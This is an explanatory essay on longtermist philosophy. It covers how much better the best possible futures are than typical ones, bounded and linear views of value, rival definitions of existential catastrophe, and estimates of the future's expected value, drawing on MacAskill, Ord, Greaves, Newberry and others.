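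Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure this range. They surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 97 replies after removing likely bots. Respondents compared the most intense pleasure they could remember with the second most intense, and did the same for pain. The median ratio was 2 for both pleasure and pain, and a quarter of the pain ratios were 5 or more. In simulations, a heavy-tailed distribution of experiences fitted the answers better than a normal distribution.

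Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cautiously conclude that human pleasures and pains span at least a factor of 100, since six or seven doublings are enough to produce that range. But the survey did not measure the gaps further down the range. The respondents' own ratings also give some reason for doubt. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median score was 9.6 for the greatest pleasure and 8.5 for the next, a ratio of only about 1.1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people rate extreme experiences too close together at the top of such scales. Another possibility is that people can't reliably quantify how much better one memory is than another.

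Research on perception points towards a narrower range. According to Weber–Fechner laws, how intense a light, sound or weight feels grows roughly with the logarithm of its physical intensity, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount of sensation. MacAskill and Assadi cite some evidence that pleasant feelings follow a similar law. They note that both findings can hold if the logarithmic rule applies within each kind of experience but some kinds are vastly better than others. For example, the joy of holding your newborn baby might be vastly greater than the pleasure of ice cream, while newborn twins would bring less than twice the joy of one.

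Intuitions about trade-offs are also evidence against a very fat tail. In their straw polls, MacAskill and Assadi found that people generally would not accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Fear of death might explain that answer, so another of their examples, which involves neither risk nor early death, is stronger evidence. You choose between ten years that are continuously as good as the best moments of your life and ten years that begin with three days of the best possible experience and are neutral after that. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so if we care only about total pleasure, preferring the first option implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times better than the best we have known. A failure of imagination could still affect this choice.

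Evolution gives some reason to distrust all of this evidence. A person can die in minutes, but nothing can improve their reproductive prospects by a comparable amount in that time. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that this is why terrible pain is much easier to induce in humans than rapturous joy. Beings with a different history or design might have joys as intense as our worst pains.

### Possible uses and likely uses

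MacAskill and Assadi argue that the fact that almost every way of arranging matter is worthless doesn't imply a fat-tailed distribution of value, in which almost everything a future civilisation does is worthless compared with the best. They point out that almost every way of arranging matter also fails to produce a working car, but that doesn't make it unlikely that General Motors will produce one. Future people will choose among a tiny and unusual fraction of the possible arrangements, so any estimate of the value they will miss has to compare the best uses with the likely ones.

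This counts against part of the earlier argument for fussiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they mean likely uses, but they also appeal to the astronomical number of things that future beings could do with resources. That number means there are many ways to miss the best use, but it is little evidence of how often people who are trying to make something good would miss it, or by how much.

MacAskill and Assadi give a precise version of the claim that the best uses are far better than the others, which they call "extremity of the best". It uses three probability distributions for value-efficiency:

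- D is the distribution that current evidence best supports for how efficiently future resources will produce value, assuming that humanity does not soon go extinct.
- D* is what remains of D after removing everything that is not positive and everything with at least 90% of the efficiency of D's 99.9th percentile.
- D° is the part of D with at least 90% of the efficiency of the very best use.

Extremity of the best holds if the mean of D° is more than a thousand times the mean of D*.

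That condition is demanding because a small share of moderately efficient uses is enough to violate it. Suppose 1% of the uses in D* are a tenth as efficient as the best use. They alone contribute 0.01 × 0.1, or a thousandth of the best, so the claim is false even if the other 99% are worth almost nothing.

MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim. They think some people will probably try to maximise the good, and a much smaller number might try to maximise the bad, which would add probability at both ends of D. Efficiency can be negative, which rules out many standard heavy-tailed distributions, and physics presumably sets an upper limit. Even if the distribution has a heavy tail, a small change in the tail's thickness can decide whether the best is ten times or ten thousand times better than the average.

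Evidence from pleasure and pain also helps little if things other than pleasure and pain matter. If getting what we want is good for us, we need to know whether a being with enormously strong desires gains more from satisfying them than we do from satisfying ours. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, we need to know whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset, and nobody knows how to answer either question.

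MacAskill can consistently doubt this claim and still think that linear views are fussy, because a gap of slightly more than twofold is enough to stop a typical use of resources from being mostly great. A thousandfold gap would make nearly every imperfect future close to worthless, but there is much better evidence for a twofold gap. An author who needs an expected score of 1% or 0.1% has to defend something closer to a thousandfold gap.

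### A ceiling on value

On a bounded view, value cannot exceed some finite limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a simple version that adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that always rises but never passes a ceiling. They acknowledge that the view has intuitive appeal, since their own common-sense intuition is that no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

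For illustration, let one unit be the amount of good in common-sense utopia, and use the curve

f(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

Value is capped at 1 on this view. A common-sense utopia has a value of 0.5, ten such societies have a combined value of 0.91, and all 10²² star systems together have a value of almost exactly 1. Inefficiency matters much less than on a linear view, because a civilisation that uses its resources badly can make up for it by using more of them.

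These numbers are calculated as if the rest of the universe were empty. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, the most natural bounded view puts the ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole, which probably contains a great deal that we cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite evidence that the universe is at least 154 times larger than the part we can reach. If the rest of it contains as much good per galaxy as the benchmark does in our part, then on the same curve common-sense utopia's score falls from 0.5 to about 10⁻²², and a future with half the benchmark's good scores 0.502. These are almost exactly the scores on a linear view, because humanity can only move the universe's value along a short stretch of the curve, which is nearly straight.

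However, the argument also requires the stretch to be short compared with the distance over which the curve bends. Some bounded curves keep bending just as sharply however far along them we go, including the hyperbolic tangent, which MacAskill and Assadi give as an example of a bounded function. If one common-sense utopia is again one unit, it scores 0.76 in an otherwise empty universe and 0.86 in a very full one, so the view doesn't become linear at all. Perhaps nobody would choose a ceiling for the whole universe on the scale of a single star system, but then the result depends on where we put the ceiling and how the curve approaches it, not only on the size of the universe.

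Tarsney and Thomas prove a related result for "variable value" views, which multiply average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. When the population our choices don't affect is large enough, these views agree with one that scores each life by how far its wellbeing exceeds that population's average. Value then grows linearly with the number of lives, but it could be negative. If aliens elsewhere are on average better off than the people in common-sense utopia, adding the utopia makes the universe worse. Tarsney and Thomas also find no general threshold for how large the unaffected population has to be.

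### A ceiling on humanity's own contribution

Common-sense utopia can keep its high score if the ceiling on value applies only to the difference humanity makes. The ceiling must also be low, because if it were far above anything we could achieve, value would again be roughly linear within our reach. But it can't be so low that the present world is already close to it, because protecting the future would then gain little, as MacAskill and Assadi observe.

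Views of this kind can favour an action that gives the universe worse prospects. For example, suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. A safe action adds 1 either way, for a total of 1 or 11. A risky action adds 12 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 8 if it is worth 10, for a total of 12 or 2. An even chance of 2 or 12 is better than an even chance of 1 or 11. Yet if we apply the curve above only to our own contribution, the safe action scores 0.5 and the risky one averages 0.02. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this as a major problem for these views.

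Tarsney and Thomas object to a similar restriction that counts only the parts of the universe our actions could affect. Under average utilitarianism with this restriction, two people who have the same values and information but act at different times can produce an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have produced.

Even with a low ceiling, the score depends on how we combine good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering. Let g be the amount of good and b the amount of bad, in units that cancel each other out on a linear view. *Separate aggregation* applies the curve to each and then adds the results. *Joint aggregation* subtracts first and applies the curve to what is left:

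separate: f(g) + f(−b)  joint: f(g − b)

Suppose a mixed future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, while a pure future has 5 units of good and no bad. On the curve above, separate aggregation gives the mixed future 0.41 and the pure one 0.83. Joint aggregation gives the mixed future 0.90 and the pure one still 0.83, so the ranking reverses.

Joint aggregation is easygoing because a vast civilisation can contain a lot of suffering and still have a huge surplus of good. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this view implausible because of what they call "scale tipping". It implies that if the good and bad across millions of galaxies exactly cancelled out, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

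MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that badness has a floor. They imagine a solar system full of beings facing excruciating pain, and a technology that would either make the population ten times larger or bring it to a painless end before the suffering starts. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, using the technology is better than not using it only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. (Their text gives the condition as a chance below 0.1, apparently swapping the two probabilities.) A view with no floor for badness but a low ceiling for goodness may favour extinction. If common-sense utopia is near the ceiling, a cosmos devoted to suffering could be about 10²² times as bad as the best future is good, so even a tiny chance of it makes the expected value of survival negative.

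### One bad star system in 10²²

On separate aggregation, a tiny amount of bad can cancel much of the value of a great deal of good, even if badness has a floor. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a view that treats good and bad symmetrically and counts common-sense utopia as at least halfway to the ceiling. By symmetry, one star system's worth of bad is at least halfway to the floor. If a civilisation fills all 10²² star systems and one of them is bad, the good brings the civilisation's value almost to 1 but the bad takes away at least 0.5, so the civilisation cannot be mostly great.

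The table illustrates how the same curve applies to four futures. It assumes that good and bad count equally per star system and that every good system is as efficient as possible.

| Future | Linear view | Low ceiling, separate | Low ceiling, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia around one star | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An ideal Milky Way | 1 in 20 billion | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| All systems settled, one of them bad | almost 1 | just under 0.5 | almost 1 |
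| All systems settled, one in ten bad | 0.8 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

The number of reachable galaxies matters little on either view with a low ceiling, because the Milky Way is already enough. With separate aggregation, the important feasibility question is whether a large civilisation could avoid nearly all suffering and wrongdoing.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that it could not, and that a civilisation of this size must contain at least one star system's worth of bad. The future without any bad can then no longer be the benchmark. The best remaining future has a value of just under 0.5 on the old scale. Dividing by this new benchmark raises the same future's score from just under 0.5 to about 1, although nothing in it has changed.

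The view is still strict after this slight lowering of the benchmark, since a future with ten bad systems instead of one scores only 0.18. But suppose the unavoidable minimum is one bad system in a million, or 10¹⁶ systems. A future could then contain up to twice that many bad systems and still be mostly great, so the permitted share of bad systems rises from less than one in 10²² to two in a million.

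## Lost potential and lost expected value

The scores so far compare a single future with the benchmark. We need a different measure for a catastrophe, because it changes which futures humanity can still reach and how likely each one is. We could measure how much it lowers the value of the best future still achievable, or how much it lowers the expected value of the future. An event can eliminate nearly all the expected value without changing the best achievable future.

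Longtermists call the gravest such events *existential catastrophes* and have drawn on both lost potential and lost expected value to define them. A definition limited to extinction would leave out too much. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) lists disasters that some people would survive, including a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. She also points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, so extinction can be a catastrophe only if it is premature. Even premature extinction might not be one if equally intelligent and sentient successors took our place.

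### What Bostrom and Ord count as achievable

In 2013 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. His list of the ways this could happen shows what he counts as achievable, because it centres on *technological maturity*, the stage at which a civilisation has about as much economic productivity and control over nature as is feasible. Humanity could die out before reaching maturity, or survive but never reach it because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing or levels off. It could also reach maturity in an irredeemably flawed form, or reach it and then ruin its prospects before making full use of its capabilities.

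This definition assumes that humanity could have whatever the most advanced technology would allow. A peaceful society that permanently stops inventing things would therefore count as having suffered an existential catastrophe, even if nobody notices.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Losing our potential, he explains, means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These might contain no people, no civilisation, or a civilisation in some terrible form. He adds that if our potential greatly exceeds what we have now, permanently locking in the present state of the world would also be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but may have lost most of what life could have offered.

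*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Convergence Analysis' summary of this literature, notes that Ord sets no exact threshold for how much potential must be lost, saying only that very little can remain. It also notes that he deliberately does not define how the set of possible futures determines our potential. People with very different values can therefore accept his definition, but it doesn't specify what to measure. Our potential might be the value of the best future in the set, or it might also depend on how likely each future is.

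### A tyranny with a way out

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) tests the definitions on two imaginary regimes. In the first, a totalitarian government uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and there is no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Bostrom's definition correctly places the catastrophe at the regime's takeover, when humanity lost almost everything, whereas the extinction definition places it at the eruption.

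In the other example, humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If we deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, we exclude the kind of event we most want to prevent. If we call it one and people later escape, the loss we called permanent turns out to have been temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

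Suppose that before the takeover the future has an expected value of 0.4, where the benchmark is 1. The regime leaves a 1% chance of escape, after which humanity's prospects would be as good as before. Otherwise the future is worth almost nothing. The takeover therefore reduces the expected value by about 99%, to roughly 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, even though the best achievable future is still worth 1.

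A large loss of potential can also come with only a small loss of expected value. Suppose that value is proportional to the number of galaxies settled, that probes travelling at a fifth of light speed could reach 0.8% of the galaxies reachable at nearly light speed, and that the chance of ever building the faster probes is one in a million. If humanity permanently abandons research into the faster probes, the best achievable future loses more than 99% of its value. If the expected value was initially 0.4% of the value of that best future, it falls by only about 0.025%.

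| Event (illustration) | Best achievable future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | 1 → 0 | 0.4 → 0 |
| Tyranny with no escape | 1 → about 0 | 0.4 → about 0 |
| Tyranny with a 1% chance of escape | 1 → 1 | 0.4 → 0.004 |
| Escape from that tyranny | 1 → 1 | 0.004 → 0.4 |
| Giving up on fast probes | 1 → 0.008 | 0.004 → just under 0.004 |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event like the escape an *existential eucatastrophe*, because it greatly increases the expected value of the future. They suggest that the origin of life was probably another.

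If the chance of escape later disappears, they say, humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes, the regime's takeover and the loss of that chance. In the example, the takeover reduces expected value by 0.396 and the loss of the chance reduces it by 0.004. Both count because the definition measures each loss against what was left at the time. Two losses can therefore both be existential catastrophes even when, as here, one is 99 times larger than the other on the original scale.

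### Is potential just expected value?

Greaves argues that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value. She reaches this conclusion by rejecting two other readings, both of which Ord mentions in a note.

If our potential is the value of the best future that remains possible, it may never fall. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. We could count only realistic possibilities, but a possibility is realistic only if it is probable enough, so potential would again depend on probabilities. The tyranny with a 1% chance of escape is also a problem for this reading. Ord himself says that a catastrophe can leave a remote chance of recovery, which is hard to explain if potential depends only on the best future still open.

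Alternatively, our potential might be the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are terrible because we don't expect people to act well afterwards. For example, a permanent dictatorship would no longer be a problem if we assumed that everyone, including the dictators, would do what is best.

Greaves thinks that once probabilities count, the natural step is to weight each future's value by its probability, which gives expected value. This is a convincing way to decide which events to prevent, but it loses the ordinary distinction between having potential and fulfilling it. We can say that a gifted student has great potential but will probably waste it. Convergence Analysis similarly distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it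 well.

The distinction between lost potential and lost expected value matters for MacAskill's estimate that a surviving humanity will get less than 10% of what it could. If humanity's expected share is already 0.1, the other 0.9 can go unrealised without any single event causing it. Measured by expected value, humanity hasn't lost the 0.9, because it was never likely to get it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition, which compares us with the most optimistic future available, makes every failure to achieve a eucatastrophe a catastrophe. They find it more natural to reserve "catastrophe" for events.

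### Which probabilities, and when

Expected value depends on whose probabilities we use and when we assign them. Greaves first considers a definition that doesn't use probabilities, on which an existential catastrophe is any event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. On that definition, the tyranny with a 1% chance of escape is only 99% likely to be a catastrophe. Helping someone across the road could also be a catastrophe, if the delay changes which people are later born and one of their descendants becomes a permanent dictator. Greaves calls this "arguably a little strange", though she doesn't think it is clearly wrong. This definition gives us no reason to stop helping people across roads, since refusing to help could just as easily have the same result.

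Her preferred definition uses probabilities from before the event. Let p be the current probabilities, p_C the probabilities on the supposition that an event C happens, and p_X those on the supposition that humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if and only if

E(V; p) − E(V; p_C) > α × [E(V; p) − E(V; p_X)]

where V is value and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable. The tyranny qualifies even with α at 90%, since 0.396 is more than 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Only differences in value appear in the formula, so it works wherever we put the zero point.

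The definition assumes that extinction would be a loss, as Greaves acknowledges. If the future's expected value were negative, the right-hand side of the inequality would be negative too, and an event that changed nothing would qualify as an existential catastrophe. People who expect survival to do more harm than good therefore need a different comparison.

The supposition can also give the wrong result. Greaves imagines a permanent dictatorship. Only its inner circle knows it is permanent, and everyone else hopes to overthrow it. Suppose that on the public's evidence there is a 20% chance that the regime is permanent, and that the future is worth 0.4 if it isn't. The expected value is 0.32. If people then discover the truth, their estimate falls to nearly 0. Conditioning, the ordinary method of updating probabilities, therefore counts the discovery as an existential catastrophe, even though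 the discovery only revealed a disaster that had already happened.

Greaves avoids this with *counterfactual imaging*, a method from decision theory. We take each possible world in which the event doesn't happen and move its probability to the worlds that might have resulted if the event had happened. Finding evidence of a permanent dictatorship doesn't make a dictatorship permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 20% and the expected value at 0.32.

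The same distinction applies to discoveries about the benchmark. Suppose physicists proved that no probe could travel faster than half the speed of light. On a linear view, this might remove most of the expected value we thought the future had. The proof could count as an existential catastrophe under conditioning, but not under imaging, because we would only have learned what had always been true.

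Cotton-Barratt and Ord say briefly that they have objective probabilities in mind. Greaves asks what those could be. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the fundamental physical probability of the actual future has always been 1, and nothing that happens can change it. She thinks the objective approach has to use chances from higher-level descriptions of the world, like the one John F. Kennedy gave when he put the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But biology, psychology and the social sciences describe the world at different levels, and it isn't clear which level's chances to use. Greaves therefore leans towards *evidential* probabilities, which measure how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome.

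The probabilities used to calculate expected value also contain a feasibility assumption. Each possible future is weighted by how likely it is given our evidence, so nobody has to draw a line between achievable and unachievable futures. But evidence about events billions of years away is hard to find.

### Putting probabilities on the ceiling

Bostrom estimates how many people could live if everything went well. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, tries to estimate how many we should expect. He describes four scenarios, estimates how long humanity would last and how many people could live per century in each, and lets readers choose the probabilities.

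For Earth, Newberry uses the fossil record and the typical lifespans of mammalian species, and expects humanity to last about a million years. At 11 billion lives per century, that gives around 100 trillion lives. For the Solar System, he starts from the Sun's power output, which is about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth. Scaling up the population to match gives 20 quintillion people, which over 25 million centuries comes to about 10²⁷ lives.

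| How far humanity spreads | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Affectable universe | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

Those totals come from Newberry's summary table. In his text, he gives 10³⁵ biological lives for the Milky Way and 10⁴⁶ for the affectable universe, a tenfold difference from the table in each case. He describes the report as a working draft that likely contains errors.

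A tenfold difference matters much less than the probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of filling the affectable universe with biological people should expect at least 10⁴³ lives from that possibility alone. The 10¹⁴ lives on Earth would add almost nothing to the total. An average over all the possibilities therefore still depends on assumptions about the best case. On a linear view, almost all of the average comes from the largest scenario with a non-negligible probability.

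Newberry's headline figure of about 10³⁰ lives is far lower than his own scenarios suggest. It is consistent with his table only if the chance of filling the affectable universe is below one in 10¹⁵, yet he writes that it would be unduly sceptical to regard intergalactic travel as close to impossible.

Newberry also considers an extremely conservative reader, who gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. She expects only a trillionth of future resources to support digital minds, each of which uses a billionth of what a biological person needs. Newberry reports 10²⁸ expected lives for this reader. Multiplying his central estimates gives far fewer, with 10⁻⁴ × 10²⁷ = 10²³ biological lives and about a thousandth as many digital ones. His model draws its inputs at random from ranges and averages the results, so extreme draws may explain some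 of the gap. Both totals are enormous because one unlikely scenario contains so many more lives than the likely one.

### If the danger never passes

Large totals like these depend on humanity surviving for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this requires the risk of catastrophe to fall far and stay low. Many people who cite the totals also believe that the risk is high today, and these beliefs are hard to reconcile unless the risk is going to fall.

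Suppose that humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century, and that each century it survives is worth v. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, where v is the value of one century. At Newberry's estimate of 11 billion lives per century, that is 44 billion lives, fewer than the roughly 100 billion people who have already lived. At a risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999v, or about 11 trillion lives. His figure of 100 trillion lives requires a risk of about 0.01% per century.

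Suppose we remove the risk for this century only. This raises the chance of surviving the century by r. Surviving is worth v/r, counting this century and everything expected after it, so the gain is r × v/r = v, whatever the risk is. If the risk is 0.1% per century rather than 20%, surviving is worth 200 times as much, but there is only 1/200 as much risk to remove. Complete safety for a century is therefore worth one century of human life, which is a lot but nowhere near astronomical.

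Longtermists can reply that risk is unlikely to stay constant. Ord expects that humanity could reach "existential security", where risk is low and stays low. If risk is 20% this century and 0.01% per century from then on, surviving this century is worth 10,000v, and eliminating this century's risk gains 2,000v. Settling other planets might help humanity reach existential security. Newberry notes that nearly all known natural catastrophes affect only Earth, although human-made dangers might spread to the settlements too.

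The reply doesn't require confidence that the danger will pass. Newberry argues that an early catastrophe can take away at most the million years he expects humanity to last naturally, while lasting security could add hundreds of millions. Suppose there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% per century for ever and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this one. Removing this century's danger is then worth 0.99v + 0.01 × 2,000v, or about 21v. If the 1% chance is instead of risk falling to one in a million per century, the gain is about 2,000v.

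This is a good answer to anyone who treats constant risk as certain, but it gives much weaker support for any particular number. Nearly all the value in the last calculation comes from the 1% chance, and nobody has observed a technological civilisation with a risk of one in a million per century. Changing the 1% to 0.01% cuts the gain a hundredfold, and it's hard to see what evidence would show which figure is right.

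The calculation also keeps the population fixed. The philosopher Christian Tarsney's model of space settlement instead lets humanity spread outwards at a steady speed, so that the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. It also includes a constant chance per year of some event that cancels whatever difference we made today. Growth makes the level of risk matter much more. For illustration, if the population after t centuries is proportional to t³ and disaster strikes at a constant rate r per century, the expected total is proportional to

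∫ t³e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴, from now to the infinite future

Reducing r from 20% to 0.1% per century multiplies this total by 1.6 billion, compared with only about 250 if the population is constant. The growth can't continue once the reachable stars run out, so the formula exaggerates the gain at very low risk. At 20%, however, the expansion would almost certainly end within a few thousand years, so the size of the affectable universe would hardly matter.

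### An average that may not exist

Every calculation so far has assumed that the future has an expected value. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that it may not have one, at least for people who add up the value of all lives impartially and are neutral about risk. This problem can arise even if every possible future has a finite value.

Wilkinson starts with the Pasadena game, a puzzle from decision theory. You toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the outcome has a value of 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and −2ⁿ/n when n is even. The chance of needing n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value should be

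1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

The series adds up to about 0.69 in that order. If we repeatedly take one positive term and then two negative ones, the same numbers add up to about 0.35. Other orders can give any total. The outcomes of a gamble have no privileged order, so the game has no expected value, and we can't use expected value theory to judge whether it is better or worse than anything else.

The same can happen with a smooth curve of probabilities. Wilkinson gives the example of a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0,

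p(v) = 1 / [π(1 + v²)]

whose tails are so fat that the positive half contributes infinity and the negative half minus infinity. Its symmetry suggests an average of 0, but infinity minus infinity is undefined.

One argument for applying this to the real future is that someone might play the Pasadena game some day. Any chance of that, however small, would leave the whole future without an expected value. Wilkinson finds this argument inconclusive, because we may know enough to give the game a probability of exactly zero. He puts more weight on our ignorance of the distant future. We have almost no specific evidence about what happens after some very remote time, but it would be wildly overconfident to say there is no chance of anyone surviving until then. Wilkinson models life after that time as isolated clusters that reproduce, and argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution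 as troublesome as the ones above.

If he is right, f is undefined, and so is the fraction F = f/f*. Known upper and lower limits on value would solve this, because values between two finite limits always have an average. Bounded moral views set such limits directly. Physics would also set them if we were certain of the size of the endowment and how much value each unit could produce, but open questions about dark energy and reversible computing show that we are far from certain.

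Wilkinson doesn't conclude that we should give up on impartial, additive and risk-neutral views. He proposes a stronger extension of expected value theory that might let us compare such prospects on those views. Such comparisons might be all we need to choose between actions. But we can sometimes rank two prospects without being able to assign a number to either, and a claim like "less than 10% as good" requires a number.

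### Whose idea of potential?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) accuse the field of building one group's ideal future into the definition of existential risk. They call this the *techno-utopian approach* and say it combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the view that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the human). Their main example is a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. They write that this future is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, just like extinction in a nuclear war, and they think few people would accept this.

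Some critics share the values in question. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, strongly favours total views of population ethics but objects that the standard term covers a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the Sun dies. Under that term, if everyone adopted a moral view on which a larger population is unnecessary, their agreement would itself count as an existential catastrophe. Arepo would rather describe events by how much expected value they put at risk.

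Cremer and Kemp argue, however, that switching to "potential" or "expected value" only hides the problem. Ord leaves potential undefined, but he devotes the last chapter of his book to a hopeful account of expansion into space, and he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then work out what its potential is, in a period of collective thought he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify threats to our potential until we know what it is.

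The best response to the charge against expected value is that the definition works with any account of value, and whether a loss counts as an existential catastrophe depends on which account we use. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of settling the cosmos, which would be worth 1, and will otherwise live on Earth like Cremer and Kemp's billion-year society. On a linear view, that society is worth almost 0, so the expected value of the future is about 0.1, and giving up the chance of settlement destroys almost all of it. On a view where the society is worth 0.5, because a good life on Earth is already halfway to the ceiling, the expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Giving up settlement lowers it to 0.5, a loss of 9%, which is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

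This answers the claim that the definition itself is techno-utopian, but not the complaint about how people use it. Anyone who publishes a list of existential risks has to assume some view of value. Cremer and Kemp want them to state it, and suggest studying the risks of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethical question of which futures are worth having.

That separation works best when the assessment depends least on values. Cremer and Kemp accept that an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good options and that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter. We can try to prevent those without agreeing on the best achievable future. We can't set that disagreement aside for permanent technological stagnation, which destroys almost all the value on the linear view and 9% on the other.

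## The best feasible future defined by a percentile

A billion quiet years on Earth can count as a catastrophe or a success depending on what else humanity could have had. The definitions of catastrophe leave each author to settle that. Moorhouse and MacAskill take the answer from a probability distribution instead. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, they define a best feasible future as any future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over all futures. Imagine ranking every way the future could go from worst to best and giving each a probability. The benchmark is the point with one chance in 10,000 at or above it. Writing V for the value of the future and f* for the benchmark, we can state the rule as

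f* = the largest x for which P(V ≥ x) is at least 0.0001

"Feasible" here means likely enough, not just physically possible. A perfect society that breaks no law of nature but has a one-in-a-million chance of coming about is above the benchmark. So is anything that people could easily do but almost certainly won't. For example, it is physically and economically possible for everyone on Earth to give away half their income tomorrow, but the chance that they will is far below one in 10,000. A wonderful future that nobody planned is still feasible if the luck it needs is not too extreme.

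The percentile definition affects the claim that an ideal society filling the Milky Way would score one 20-billionth on a linear view. That score requires at least a one-in-10,000 chance that a civilisation will put nearly all 20 billion reachable galaxies to nearly the best use. If, for illustration, an ideal Milky Way had a 1% chance and anything better had a one-in-100,000 chance, the ideal Milky Way would be the benchmark and score 1, however many galaxies were reachable. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that widespread settlement of other star systems is feasible and even likely if humanity survives. But settling the galaxies is much easier than using them almost perfectly, and their essay argues that near-perfect uses are a narrow target. If the 99.99th-percentile civilisation settles all the reachable galaxies and gets 30% of their possible value, the Milky Way society scores one 6-billionth.

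The definition makes every future above the 99.99th percentile a best feasible future, and the essay gives a guaranteed best feasible future a value of 1. But some of those futures are presumably better than others, so they can't all be worth exactly 1. The sensible reading is that a future at the 99.99th percentile is worth 1 and any better future is worth more.

"All futures" includes those in which humanity soon dies out. If the chance of survival is 80%, the best 0.01% of all futures are the best 0.0125% of the futures in which humanity survives. This difference is small, but it would be large if survival were very unlikely.

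### A very well-informed forecaster

A percentile needs a probability distribution, and one based on our own beliefs would be a poor choice because we know so little about what the best futures contain. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow a different kind of probability from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). In that essay, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. Calling such an institution stable means that it will very probably last, so they had to explain what "probably" means over such a long period.

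They call their answer *pseudo-objective* probability. It is the probability that an observer would give an event if she had watched the whole history of millions of civilisations similar to ours. She knows how often such civilisations settle space, fall under permanent dictatorships or destroy themselves. She can't predict the weather on a given day centuries ahead, or which genes future people will inherit, and she treats such things as random.

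Pseudo-objective probabilities let us be uncertain about a fact that is the same for everybody. With fully objective probabilities, the actual future of a deterministic universe would be its own benchmark, whereas if probabilities were only someone's opinion, everyone would have a private benchmark. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that an institution is 50% likely to be very stable if we think there is a 50% chance that the observer is confident it will last. Similarly, we can be unsure where the benchmark is without thinking that our uncertainty changes it.

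But the observer's knowledge also creates a problem, because the more she can predict, the narrower her distribution becomes and the closer its 99.99th percentile comes to what will actually happen. Suppose a good future is worth 1, a mediocre one is worth 0.1, and we think each is equally likely. Using our probabilities, the benchmark is 1 and the expected score is 0.55. Now suppose the outcome depends on some fact about human nature that the observer knows and we don't, so she is 99.999% sure which future is coming. If it is the mediocre one, the best feasible value is 0.1, so the mediocre future scores 1. If it is the good one, that also scores 1. The expected score rises from 0.55 to about 1, even though the future is no better.

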